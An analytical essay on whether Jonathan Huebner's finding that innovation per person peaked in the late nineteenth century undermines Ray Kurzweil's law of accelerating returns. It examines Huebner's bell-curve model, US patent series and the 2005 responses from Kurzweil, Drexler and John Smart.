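# Declining innovation per person as a challenge to accelerating returns

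## What accelerating returns claims, and why innovations per person matter to it

Accelerating returns is the claim that key measures of technological progress grow exponentially or faster because people use each generation of technology to build a better one more quickly. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form and called it a law. The physicist Jonathan Huebner challenged it in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), where he argued from a count of innovations that the rate per person had peaked in 1873.

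Kurzweil mostly measured what technology can do. Huebner counted innovations. Much of the dispute comes down to how those two things relate.

### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated technology as an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution. The more capable methods from each stage help to create the next. The standard example is computers, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand. By the time of *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), engineers worked at computer workstations, and the computers computed many details of their successors' designs. Kurzweil added a second feedback, in which people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases.

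The "returns" are capability measures such as speed and cost-effectiveness. Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of how much calculating speed $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That quantity doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001, on his figures, it was doubling every year.

He also offered a small model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a speed proportional to V. Put together, these give

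dW/dt = kW

where k is a constant. Knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge already there, which is what exponential growth means. If spending on computation, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and now the percentage growth rate rises exponentially too. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. The assumption carrying most of the weight is that better computers add to knowledge in strict proportion to their power. Anyone who thinks discoveries get harder as they pile up will want to stop him there.

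Computing was only one case of Kurzweil's law. He held that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. (Doubling every decade would give about 14,800 years of progress, but Kurzweil also expected the doubling time to shrink.) The evidence for this wider claim is much looser than the computing data. It consists largely of examples of how long inventions took to spread, such as about a century for the printing press and a few years for mobile phones and the web. A reliable count of innovations across all fields would test the claim more directly.

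### Linear, exponential and S-shaped growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts almost exactly like an exponential, passes a midpoint, and then levels off towards a ceiling. The S-curve in the table follows the formula 1,025 / (1 + 2^(10 − t)), where t is the step.

| Step | Linear (add 1 per step) | Exponential (double per step) | S-curve (ceiling 1,025) | S-curve's gain since the row above |
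|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60 | 44 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 205 | 145 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 513 | 308 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 820 | 307 |
| 14 | 15 | 16,384 | 965 | 145 |

At step 6 the S-curve is only 6% below the exponential, a gap that noise in any historical series would easily hide. The gap grows to 20% by step 8 and 50% at the midpoint, step 10. How much an S-curve slows depends on how much of its ceiling it has already reached, which is about 6% at step 6. So a long run of exponential data is poor evidence that no ceiling exists. The gains in the last column rise until the midpoint and then fall symmetrically, while the level keeps rising throughout.

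Kurzweil's law allows for the limits of individual technologies. Each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, and overall growth stays exponential because a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit. His favourite example is the vacuum tube. Engineers shrank tubes during the 1950s until they could shrink them no further and still hold a vacuum, and by then transistors already had a niche in portable radios. Kurzweil counted five such methods in computing, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits, and expected a sixth. He accepted that matter and energy set some final limit, but did not expect growth to reach it this century.

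In computing, new technologies did take over as older ones matured, so the maturing of one technology is not enough to show that progress is ending. But past takeovers don't guarantee another. Kurzweil (2006) conceded this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, writing that one may extend an exponential trend only after checking that the methods needed to sustain it are available and will not saturate. Huebner instead proposed a single ceiling for technology as a whole.

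### Level, growth rate and count

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The level of technology is what it can do at a given date, such as calculations per second for $1,000. The growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. The innovation count is the number of new things people introduced in a period.

How the count affects the level depends on what each innovation does. Kurzweil held that innovation is "multiplicative, not additive", meaning that inventors improve things by a factor. Suppose a field produces 70 innovations a year and each improves performance by 1%. Performance then doubles in a year, since 1.01 multiplied by itself 70 times is about 2. Another 70 the next year double it again, so a constant count produces exponential growth in the level. A rising count increases the growth rate and a falling count reduces it, though the level still rises every year.

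If each innovation instead adds a fixed amount, a constant number of innovations per year produces linear growth, and exponential growth requires that number to rise exponentially. Real innovations don't consistently add either a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, and they differ enormously in size. Sanders (1962), in *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity*, found no accepted unit for counting them. He quoted an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* list of the seven greatest inventions that includes the control of fire and tinned food.

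### Why divide by population

People who count innovations have two main sources. One is the chronology, a dated list of events in science and technology compiled by historians or, more recently, by software. The other is the patent record, which is far larger and more regular but covers only inventions that someone chose to patent and a patent office approved. Patents can also be used to study how innovations change in character. Funk and Owen-Smith, in a 2017 study listed in the inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), examined 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005 and judged the average patent less destabilizing to earlier technology than those of the late 1970s and early 1980s. But patents could become less destabilizing whether their number rose or fell.

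A raw count from either source usually needs to be normalized, meaning divided by something else to get a rate, and the choice of divisor can reverse the trend. In *Invention and the Patent System*, a study for the US Congress, Gilfillan (1964) reported that the number of US patents Americans received rose from an average of 12,726 a year in 1879–81 to 40,154 in 1961, while the number per million people fell from 254 to 219. Kurzweil's chart of the patent record, *U.S. Patents Granted*, plots the total. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* also stresses the distinction between per capita and aggregate progress, and reports no slowdown on some of its metrics.

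The rate of innovation per person matters to accelerating returns because the feedback in the law works through people. If existing technology helps people make new technology, an inventor in 1960 had far more to work with than one in 1880, and should on average have produced more. The sociologist Hornell Hart made a similar argument. He regarded inventions as combinations of existing elements, and made the speed of change depend partly on how many elements there were to combine. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of elements, from 45 pairs with 10 elements to 4,950 with 100. Hart also listed other conditions, including how fast news of an invention travels and how badly people want a problem solved, so he did not think the supply of combinations was enough by itself.

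A total count of innovations cannot test accelerating returns, because twice as many people will tend to invent twice as much even if technology doesn't help them. Dividing by population removes this effect and gives the average number of innovations per person, which should rise if the feedback from technology to invention is strong. If the average falls, something is cancelling the help that inventors get from their tools. Perhaps the remaining discoveries are harder, a smaller share of people invent, or the count misses what they do.

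Declining innovation per person is evidence against the mechanism, but it bears less directly on the curves. In the earlier example of a field with 70 innovations a year, if the population doubles while the number of innovations stays the same, the rate per person halves but performance still doubles annually. Kurzweil's computing series is also compatible with a decline. Its growth rate roughly tripled over the twentieth century, while the world's population grew from about 1.6 billion to about 6 billion. If all innovations in computing had been the same size, three times as many a year would have been enough to triple the growth rate, and the number per person in the world would have fallen.

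Falling innovation per person doesn't refute exponential growth, but it changes what the growth depends on. Progress that speeds up because each inventor gets more productive could continue with a fixed number of inventors, but if it speeds up only because there are more inventors or because they have more money, it needs those inputs to keep growing. Economists express this by writing growth as research effort times the productivity of that effort. Kurzweil's equations have terms for knowledge, computing power and spending, but none for people.

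### Counting inventions before 2005

The question long predates Huebner. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), the sociologists William Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan were among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically, before economists did. Another sociologist, Pitirim Sorokin, published counts of discoveries and inventions. *Is the rate of intellectual discovery slowing?* (2009), a personal blog post, revisited Sorokin's numbers but found it unclear what he had counted. It used US patents per head since 1900 instead, and the blogger saw no slowing in them. The decline Gilfillan found came from data that started and ended earlier, and he had left out patents granted to foreign residents.

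Alfred Stafford published "Is the Rate of Invention Declining?" in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1952. He had written his doctoral thesis on patent statistics at the University of Chicago, where Ogburn taught. According to a summary in the U.S. Senate's *Economic Aspects of Patents and the American Patent System* (1958), Stafford attributed the decline in patented inventions partly to the growing dominance of large corporations over technical research. That explanation does not require technology to be near a limit.

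Gilfillan went further than anyone else in this group, but he set aside results he disliked. He took a published list of 1,012 major inventions, discoveries and innovations since 1750 and found no change in America's output after 1880. He called this "a manifest error". His own unpublished list of the 500 socially most important inventions, from all countries, showed a fall of a fifth between the periods centred on 1885 and 1914. He dismissed that too, and came close to assuming the answer by insisting that inventing per head must have grown since a time when half of American workers were farmers and the country had one tiny invention laboratory.

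But he gave reasons to distrust the lists. Compilers understand the simple inventions of the past better than the technical ones of their own day. He estimated that inventions are recognized only about 40 years after they first work. And people judge an invention against its contemporaries, so every age seems to have its share of great ones. The power loom is famous, for example, but a comparable machine in the 1960s would have seemed like just another piece of mechanization.

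One alternative to counting innovations was to measure capability. Hart had tracked how travel speed, the length of bridge spans and similar measures changed over centuries. Gilfillan thought there were too few such series to make a general index. Sanders noticed that Hart seemed to equate technological advance with inventiveness, which again treats a level of capability as if it were a count of innovations.

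Gilfillan built separate indices for the inputs and outputs of American inventing. For output, he counted abstracts of papers in physics, chemistry and engineering; for input, he combined research spending with the numbers of researchers, students and members of professional societies. From 1880 to about 1960, output rose 105-fold and input 345-fold, so output per unit of effort fell by more than two thirds. The population grew less than fourfold, so output per person rose nearly thirtyfold while patents per person fell. The thirtyfold rise may overstate the growth in invention, because abstracts don't measure inventions directly and scientists may simply have published more. Gilfillan thought that effort had probably grown considerably faster than invention. When Huebner took up the problem four decades later, he used lists of events and patents, the two sources Gilfillan had abandoned.

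## Huebner's case that innovation per person peaked in the nineteenth century

Huebner was an outsider to the subject. He developed navigation technology at the Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, and wrote *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* independently and without funding. He told the science writer Robert Adler that he began to wonder whether technology had a limit because promised advances kept arriving later than predicted. Adler (2005) reported the result in *New Scientist* under the title *Entering a dark age of innovation*.

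Huebner argued that if technology had no limit, or only a very distant one, the average person should be producing new technologies at an ever faster rate. He found that the average person was producing them more slowly than in the nineteenth century, and concluded that a limit exists and that technology is already most of the way to it. His evidence for the slowdown is much better than his evidence for the limit.

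### Worlds with and without a limit

Huebner distinguished two limits on technology. The laws of physics set the physical limit, which rules out perpetual motion machines. The economic limit is the total technology that will ever be worth the cost of developing. For example, engineers could dig a canal across the continental United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would not be worth the money. He expected people to reach the economic limit first, and the paper deals only with that one.

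Huebner defines the innovation rate as the number of important technological developments in a year divided by the world's population. He argued that if technology has no limit, this rate should rise exponentially, through essentially the same feedback as in Kurzweil's law. If there is a limit and the population is constant, the rate starts near zero at the dawn of civilization and climbs as technologies accumulate. It peaks when people have developed half of everything worth developing, then falls towards zero without reaching it. Plotted over time, the rate forms a bell curve and the running total of developments forms an S-curve.

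Huebner listed war, economic cycles, education, raw materials, religion, forms of government and key inventions among the factors that make the rate of innovation deviate from its path. But in a world without a limit, he expected only minor deviations from exponential growth. On that premise, it is very hard to attribute a century-long decline to such factors.

The premise leaves out a third possibility, though. If each discovery makes the next one a little harder to find, the rate per person could fall to a half of its first value, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. The rate would decline forever, yet the total would grow without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper bound. A falling rate therefore rules out ever more productive inventors, but it doesn't establish that total innovation has a limit.

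### The list of events

Huebner took his events from Bunch and Hellemans's *The history of science and technology* (2004), a 776-page chronology for general readers that covers the first stone tools to robot surgery. He counted 8,583 events in it and used the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages. His data start in 1453, where the book's chapter on the Renaissance also begins. Gutenberg's movable type, listed under 1454, is among the earliest events in that period.

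The book covers subjects such as archaeology and biology as well as computers and transportation, so some of Huebner's "technological developments" are scientific discoveries rather than inventions. He accepted that the events vary widely in importance and that the choice of events is subjective, but defended the count by analogy with gross domestic product. He argued that economists with a list of important products but no prices could still count important products per person and get a useful, if cruder, indicator of the world's economic health, as long as whoever drew up the list applied the same criteria throughout. The paper depends on that condition, because if compilers cover recent decades more thinly than earlier ones, innovation will appear to decline even if it didn't.

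Huebner averaged the events by decade and divided by population. The rate rose unevenly from the fifteenth century, peaked in the decade centred on 1845, and declined through the twentieth century. He called this unexpected, and the twentieth century did bring more schooling, major advances in science and the computer. People made more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but the population grew by a larger proportion. Huebner inferred that it had become harder for the average person to develop a new technology.

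He also saw the effects of war in the data. The rate dipped during both world wars, while the 1840s, on his reading, had no major war. An earlier peak in the second half of the seventeenth century, when Newton developed calculus, came after the Thirty Years' War and the English civil wars and before the wars of the League of Augsburg and the Spanish Succession. Huebner picked out this pattern by eye from a few peaks and troughs and didn't test it statistically.

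### The bell curve and its formula

To summarize the data, Huebner started from the ordinary bell curve that his simplified model predicts for a constant population:

r = (k/σ) exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here r is the innovation rate per person, t is the year, μ is the year of the peak, σ is the spread of the curve in years and k is a constant. With a larger population, he reasoned, the bell should be taller and narrower. He therefore made σ shrink as the population P grows, by setting σ = C1 P^(−C2), where C1 and C2 are constants. Substituting this into the first formula and renaming the constants gives

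r = k1 P^k2 exp(−k3 [P^k2 (t − μ)]²)

With P in billions and r in events per billion people per year, the best fit to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 has k1 = 15.11, k2 = 0.3078, k3 = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. These values give a spread of about 170 years for a world of one billion people, and about 97 years for the six billion people alive in 2000.

In 2000, for example, the population was 6.16 billion, and 6.16 to the power 0.3078 is 1.75. Multiplying this by 168, the number of years since 1832, gives 294. The square of 294 is about 86,400, and multiplying that by k3 gives 1.50, so the exponential factor is exp(−1.50), or 0.224. The term in front of it is 15.11 × 1.75, or 26.4. The rate for 2000 is therefore 26.4 × 0.224, or about 5.9 events per billion people.

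The table repeats this for other years and multiplies each rate by the population to get the number of events per year. The populations for 1873 and 1900 come from the McEvedy and Jones estimates that Huebner used, as tabulated by the U.S. Census Bureau, with the 1873 figure interpolated between 1850 and 1900. The later populations come from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Population (billions) | Fitted rate (events per billion people per year) | Fitted total (events per year) |
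|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.38 | 16.1 | 22 |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1973 | 3.91 | 10.4 | 41 |
| 1980 | 4.44 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.16 | 5.9 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.14 | 2.8 | 23 |

The fitted rate peaks in 1873, although μ is 1832 and the highest decade in the data is centred on 1845. After 1832 the exponential factor lowers the rate, gently at first, while population growth raises it through P^k2, and the two effects balance in 1873. The curve is also very flat near its peak, with 15.9 events per billion people in 1850, 16.1 in 1873 and 15.7 in 1900, a range of about 2%. The much-quoted date of 1873 is therefore far more precise than the evidence allows, and "the second half of the nineteenth century" would be a fairer description of the peak.

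The fitted number of events per year keeps rising for another century, until about 1980, so the yearly total was still growing for most of the period in which Huebner saw a decline per person. Only the last two decades or so of his data come after that peak. By 2024, the formula puts the yearly total back at roughly its 1873 level, with nearly six times as many people alive.

### From the curve to "85% of the limit"

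Multiplying r by P gives the number of events in each year. Huebner added these up over all time, past and future, and called the sum the economic limit of technology. The level of technology in any year is the share of that sum reached by then. On this measure, the world was at 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

The curve implies a total of roughly 8,600 events. About 7,300 of them fall before 2004, leaving some 1,300 for the entire future, about as many as the curve assigns to the last third of the twentieth century. The 85% figure is a ratio of two areas under the curve. Adler linked it to the point where the extrapolated curve hits zero, but the curve never does. The formula gives a long tail of ever rarer innovations, though Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, a column in the magazine *Reason*, wrote that Huebner projected a technological dead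 end by mid-century.

Huebner's "level" is a running count that weights every innovation equally. A level at 85% of the limit means that people have made 85% of the innovations such a list would ever contain, not that computers or engines have reached 85% of their possible performance. If innovations multiply performance, as Kurzweil believed, the last 15% could still raise it enormously.

Oddly, the limit also depends on the size of the population. For a constant population, the area under Huebner's bell curve for r is the same whatever the population's size, because a narrower bell is taller by the same factor. But since r is a rate per person, the total number of innovations is that area multiplied by the population, so a world of two billion people has twice the limit of a world of one billion. One could defend this, since a larger market makes more technologies worth their cost, but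 Huebner didn't discuss it. His estimate of the limit therefore depends partly on a forecast of population.

The future part of the area under Huebner's curve comes from the formula he chose. A bell-shaped curve that has started to fall must keep falling towards zero and enclose a finite area, so fitting one to any series that rose and then fell would have produced some limit.

### Testing the limit against exponential growth

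The abstract of *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* says that the model with a limit fits the data best, compared with one in which technology advances exponentially. To represent the exponential model, Huebner plotted the curve

L = 1.960 × 1.006963^(T − 1452)

where L is the level of technology in year T, as a percentage of the limit. This curve grows by 0.7% a year and doubles about once a century. He fitted it to the S-curve of his own model between 1453 and 1873, rather than directly to the events, and then extended it.

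| Year | Level in the model with a limit (%) | Level on the exponential curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 36 | 36 |
| 1950 | about 60 | 62 |
| 2004 | 85 | 90 |
| 2018 | 90 | 100 |
| 2038 | 95 | 114 |

At the end of Huebner's data, the two curves are only about five percentage points apart, or roughly 450 events. A chronology with about a fifth more entries for the years since 1950 would have closed the gap. The curves separate clearly only after 2004, where Huebner had no data. His cumulative totals therefore barely distinguish a world near its limit from one still growing exponentially. Checking his figures for 2018 would require extending the list, which ends in 2003, by the same criteria.

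The models differ more in their yearly numbers. Scaled to the same total, the exponential curve implies about 52 events in 2000, while the bell curve gives 36. This is the paper's best evidence for a slowdown beyond what population growth alone would produce. But it depends on how fully the compilers covered the last few decades, the part of a chronology most open to doubt.

Huebner didn't point out that innovation per person falls over the twentieth century even on his exponential curve. On that curve the number of new events per year doubles every century, but the world's population grew by a factor of 3.77 between 1900 and 2000. Innovations per person therefore fall by almost half, from about 16 per billion people to about 8.5. In the model with a limit they fall further, from 15.7 to 5.9. Since innovation per person declines on both curves, the evidence for a limit has to come from how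 steep the decline was.

This conflicts with his premise that a world without a limit would show an exponentially rising rate per person. Exponential growth in the running total raises the rate per person only if the total grows faster than the population. The total grew by 0.7% a year, while the population grew by about 1.3% a year in the twentieth century. Huebner's data are still evidence against the stronger claim that inventors as a whole become more productive as technology accumulates. They are also evidence against Kurzweil's doubling of progress every decade, if a count of events is a fair measure of progress. Doubling every decade would multiply the yearly count about a thousandfold in a century, but the fitted count rose by about 40%.

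*A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* reports no measure of how well either model fits. Huebner also did not fit other curves to the rate per person, such as one that falls and then levels off. Even if the decline in his data is real, readers have little reason to believe the 85% figure.

### The American patent series

Huebner knew that critics would object to a subjective list and to a divisor that includes many people with little chance to invent. He therefore added a second series, the number of patents the US Patent Office granted to US residents each year since 1790, divided by the US population. Patents can be counted exactly, and using the US population excludes the poor countries that accounted for much of the world's population growth but contributed little to new technology.

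This rate of invention peaked in 1916, 43 years after the fitted world curve. (Adler and Bailey both give 1915, the centre of the highest decade on Huebner's plot.) According to Bailey, the rate had halved by 1985 and was back to 75% of its peak in 1999. Huebner called the recovery a "noticeable upswing" but still judged that the series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

That much is fair, since patents per person clearly did not rise exponentially across the twentieth century. But they rose from 50% to 75% of their peak in 14 years, which a bell curve would not do after its peak, and they kept rising after his data ended. If the approach of an economic limit caused the fall before 1985, something else must explain the recovery, and that other factor may also have contributed to the fall. The patent series gives his case for a twentieth-century decline some support from outside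 the chronology, but its support for a limit is weak.

Cauwels and Sornette (2020), in *Are 'Flow of Ideas' and 'Research Productivity' in secular decline?*, later found declines in other series, using measures of scientific knowledge in areas including the life sciences. The flow of ideas had clearly declined since the early 1970s and research productivity since the early 1950s, both much later than Huebner's date. They also saw waves that coincide with three industrial and technological revolutions, especially in the United Kingdom, and took their results to support the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that science advances through occasional revolutions. If progress comes in waves, a decline may be followed by another rise, and fitting a single bell curve to it would be a mistake.

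### Why Huebner thought he had understated the decline

Huebner argued that his estimate was conservative because other reasonable choices, such as counting fewer minor improvements, would have made the decline steeper. For example, Bunch and Hellemans has 37 entries for space shuttle flights from 1981 to 2003. The first flight demonstrated new technology, but the later ones arguably added only marginal improvements, so counting them all amounts to double counting. He thought that recent entries generally contained a higher proportion of improvements to existing technologies, and that nineteenth-century entries contained more fundamental inventions.

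The shuttle example is a good one, but removing all 37 shuttle entries would lower the count by only about 4%, since the fitted curve gives about 900 events for those 23 years. To show that the real decline was steeper, Huebner would also have had to remove the minor improvements of the nineteenth century and compare the two periods, but he offered no such comparison.

His other argument was that dividing innovations by anything that grew faster than population would produce a steeper decline. On the figures he used, world GDP per person rose from $850 in 1900 to $8,175 in 2000, in international dollars of the year 2000. It grew by a factor of 9.62, while population grew by a factor of 3.77. On the fitted curve, innovations in 2000 were at 38% of their 1900 level when divided by population, and would be at 15% when divided by GDP per person, although a world total divided by one person's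 income is hard to interpret.

He made a similar case for spending on education. If the world had spent a constant share of GDP on education throughout the century, dividing by education spending per person would give the same steep decline as dividing by GDP per person. The decline would be as mild as it is with population only if that share had fallen by a factor of 2.55. Huebner lacked worldwide figures, but the American share rose from 3.3% of GDP in the 1949–50 school year to 7.7% in 2001–02. Over the same period, US education spending per person, adjusted for inflation, rose by a factor of 6.12, while the population rose by a factor of 1.90.

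These figures make the decline more puzzling, because people in 2000 had far more money and schooling than people in 1900. They provide little evidence about the cause, since falling returns to education and income could reflect a technological ceiling, harder problems, or spending that mostly went on things other than invention.

### The tree of technology and the limits of the brain

Huebner's preferred explanation was that people had already discovered most of the major fields of technology, though he presented this as a feeling. He compared technology to a tree whose trunk and major branches are whole fields, such as transportation or energy generation. "Right now we are filling out the minor branches and twigs and leaves," he told Adler. The comparison explains how patents and products can keep multiplying while fundamental inventions get rarer. It doesn't show how many branches remain,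 and neither does the count of events, because a list of past innovations contains no information about fields that nobody has thought of yet.

The paper also offers a rival explanation, that the human brain limits innovation. Huebner wrote that people now receive far more information than they can process, so sending them more will not make them more innovative. On this account, plenty of worthwhile technology may remain, but people are running out of capacity to find it.

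The distinction matters more than Huebner's short paragraph on it suggests. An economic limit is a property of technology, so better inventors would only reach it sooner, but better tools for thinking could move a limit set by the inventors' brains. Huebner acknowledged this and named several inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again, including technologies that filter and prioritize information, improvements to the brain's capacity, artificial intelligence, and a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence. Yet his conclusion puts the world about 85% of the way to "this limit", whichever of the two it is. The figure makes no sense if the limit is the brain, because the area under the curve would then measure what people with unaided brains would eventually find, and the curve would stop applying once they had help.

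At the end, Huebner left readers to consider, among other questions, whether anything else could explain the decline. He was similarly cautious about its consequences. The fitted rate falls below three events per billion people a year in 2024, and three was the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Huebner called this the "dark ages point". But he wrote that because of unknown uncertainties in the data, he could not predict precisely when the rate would reach a given level, and he told Adler that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages in 2024, "if at all". The much larger population would still produce far more innovations than medieval people did. Three events per billion people meant about one event a year in a medieval world of some 400 million, while the formula gives 23 for 2024.

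## The replies of 2005: hidden acceleration, or a slow symmetrical decline

Adler also printed replies from four people who study technological change. Kurzweil and Eric Drexler, who originated some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, rejected the measure. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank, accepted the trend but thought that innovation was becoming less visible. The Swiss physicist Theodore Modis agreed with Huebner that acceleration could not last, but expected a much slower decline.

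### Kurzweil's objection to the list

Kurzweil called the list arbitrary and said that its events had "no basis as a measure of innovation". He may have meant that someone else compiling the list would have picked different events, or that counting events is the wrong way to measure innovation.

If he meant the former, Huebner has a good answer. An arbitrary choice of events doesn't produce a trend. If Bunch and Hellemans had left out a random half of the innovations in every period, Huebner's curve would be half as high and peak in the same place. To create a false decline, they would have to have been much choosier about recent innovations than about old ones. Huebner's fitted rate for 2000 is 38% of his rate for 1900. If the true rate was constant, an innovation from 2000 had 38% of the chance of getting into the book that a comparable one from 1900 had. If the true rate doubled, it had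 19% of the chance.

Huebner assumed, without checking, that the compilers kept to the same standards, but Kurzweil gave Adler no evidence that the standards had changed. Huebner's American patent series is also less open to this objection, since no historian chose which patents to include.

Huebner's argument is weaker if Kurzweil meant that counts don't measure innovation at all. The GDP analogy in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* relies on an index that leaves out prices. A country that stopped making many cheap kinds of product and made a few very valuable ones would look poorer on such an index while its people got richer. Huebner's count could likewise fall while the average innovation became more valuable. He believed that the average recent entry was less important than the average old one, but he offered little evidence for this beyond the space shuttle.

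Kurzweil's standard is hard on Kurzweil too. His claim that overall progress doubles every decade rests on adoption times for inventions he selected himself.

### Drexler's alternative: measure capabilities

Drexler told Adler that a more direct way to quantify the history of technology is to track capabilities, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. Capability measures come in physical or monetary units and, unlike a count, show how much difference innovations make. In the earlier example of a field with 70 small innovations a year, the count stays flat while the capability measure doubles annually. A capability measure also includes improvements that no historian thought worth listing. By Huebner's own analogy with GDP, capability measures should be the better evidence wherever they exist.

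The problem is that someone has to choose which capabilities to plot, and Drexler acknowledged that their trends differ: "Some have followed exponential trends, some have not." Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, while computing has become much cheaper. Suppose that over 20 years computing per dollar doubles every two years, improving by a factor of 1,024, while the speed of travel doesn't change, a factor of 1. The ordinary average of the two factors is about 512, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 32. Neither average is much use to someone who has to be at a meeting in another city, because the flight takes as long as it did before.

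Choosing the series and weights for a capability index is as subjective as choosing which events to list, and it can change the answer more. Drexler's proposal works well for asking whether a given technology is accelerating, but it doesn't settle whether technology as a whole is.

Capability measures are also poor at capturing completely new inventions. Nobody could have plotted the quality of X-ray images before 1895, because there weren't any. The curve starts after the invention and shows only later improvements, while a count of innovations includes the invention itself. Huebner believed that the nineteenth century was unusually rich in fundamental inventions. If he was right, capability curves would miss much of what made that century different.

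Drexler also expected nanotechnology to overcome any barrier that Huebner foresaw. He predicted desktop machines that build products atom by atom, and said that although this would take many years of research, "no physical or economic obstacle" stood in the way. This forecast directly contradicts Huebner's economic limit, but it is not evidence against it. Huebner had begun his study because promised advances kept arriving late, so another forecast was unlikely to persuade him.

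Even a capability that has grown exponentially for decades may stop doing so. Ilkka Tuomi, an innovation theorist in Seville, told Adler that exponential growth is very uncommon in the real world and "usually ends when it starts to matter."

### Smart's hidden acceleration

Smart accepted Huebner's data. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* describes his review, *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World* (2005), as considering the reasons for an "apparent decline" that a few scholars had observed independently. Smart still expected a technological singularity, a point at which change becomes too fast to predict, between 2040 and 2080.

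He reconciled the two by arguing that machines were taking over the work of innovating, and that people don't see what machines do. For example, computers help to design a modern car, run the supply chain and control the factory, and Smart said that these computations had become "so incremental and abstract that we no longer see them as innovations". Progress in the product itself is also easy to miss. As Bailey put Smart's point, a list may record the automobile as one major innovation, but a Model T and a Toyota Prius have very different technologies under their hoods.

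Huebner replied that it makes no difference whether an innovation comes from humans or machines. He said an innovation is "probably a minor event" if the people who chronicle technological history don't notice it.

The argument about machines is better than it may look. Huebner divides the number of innovations by the number of people, so inventions made by machines would raise the numerator without adding to the denominator. If machines did more and more of the inventing, the rate per person should rise, as long as someone recorded what they invented. Smart's argument therefore has to rest entirely on the inventions being invisible.

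An innovation that goes unnoticed is often minor, but many minor innovations can add up to a major one. If a compiler lists only innovations that improve performance by at least 10%, a field with 70 separate 1% improvements every year would never make the list, even though its performance doubled annually. Huebner's test assesses innovations one at a time, so it can't detect this kind of progress. It can also overcount, since Bunch and Hellemans listed dozens of events from shuttle missions, and Huebner himself suggested that the later flights were marginal. Recognition also takes time, about 40 years by Gilfillan's estimate, so an innovation from 1990 that nobody had noticed by 2004 may just have been too recent to be recognized.

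Smart could still be wrong, because nineteenth-century engineers also made thousands of small improvements to steam engines, looms and ships, and the chronologies leave out most of them. Hidden innovation can explain a declining count only if the hidden share has grown. Smart gave a plausible mechanism for that growth but didn't measure it, and he conceded to Adler that "we're not measuring that very well."

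In its simplest form, his claim is also unfalsifiable, because a rising count of innovations would be taken as acceleration and a falling count as hidden acceleration. The claim can be tested only if hidden innovations must have visible effects. In that case, products that contain ever more hidden innovation should get better or cheaper at an increasing pace, even as the count falls. Drexler's capability measures are the natural way to check this.

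Computing passes that test easily, but cars do less well. The Prius of 2005 had roughly two to three times the top speed and fuel economy of the Model T, an improvement of about 1% a year over a century. It was also far safer, cleaner and easier to drive, so these two numbers understate the improvement. But Smart's own example shows that a great deal of new technology can go into a product without its main functions improving exponentially.

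The timing is also a problem for his argument. More than half of the fall in Huebner's fitted rate between 1873 and 2000 had happened by 1973, before cheap computers reached most offices and workshops. Automated design and supply chains might explain much of the later fall, but they can't explain how the decline started.

Smart also offered an explanation based on demand. In his review of *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, he suggested that innovation started by humans may level off as incomes rise, much as population growth does. His reasoning was that once technology has met people's material needs, they become less interested in developing more of it and turn to personal growth. He cited the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. On this view, people who have enough housing and transport pursue innovation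 in areas such as status, entertainment and self-esteem, where it is harder to measure.

This combines a claim that people innovate less with a claim that they innovate where nobody counts it, and the two have different implications. If people do lose interest, then human innovation is declining, as Huebner said, and only machines can keep up the acceleration. Neither claim fits the start of the decline, since very few people in 1873 had all the housing and transport they wanted. Smart's own criticism of the patent data also works against the idea that comfort dulls invention, because he found that US patents per person had climbed back to 95% of their early peak in a country that had since become much richer.

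*The hierarchy of innovation*, a later post on the blog Rough Type, makes a similar argument from Maslow's hierarchy of needs but doesn't claim that innovation is accelerating. It proposes that people are as creative as ever but have rationally moved their creativity into areas that yield "smaller-scale, less far-reaching, less visible breakthroughs". This is easier to defend than Smart's version, but it concedes more to Huebner, who could accept most of it if the breakthroughs are smaller and less far-reaching as well as less visible.

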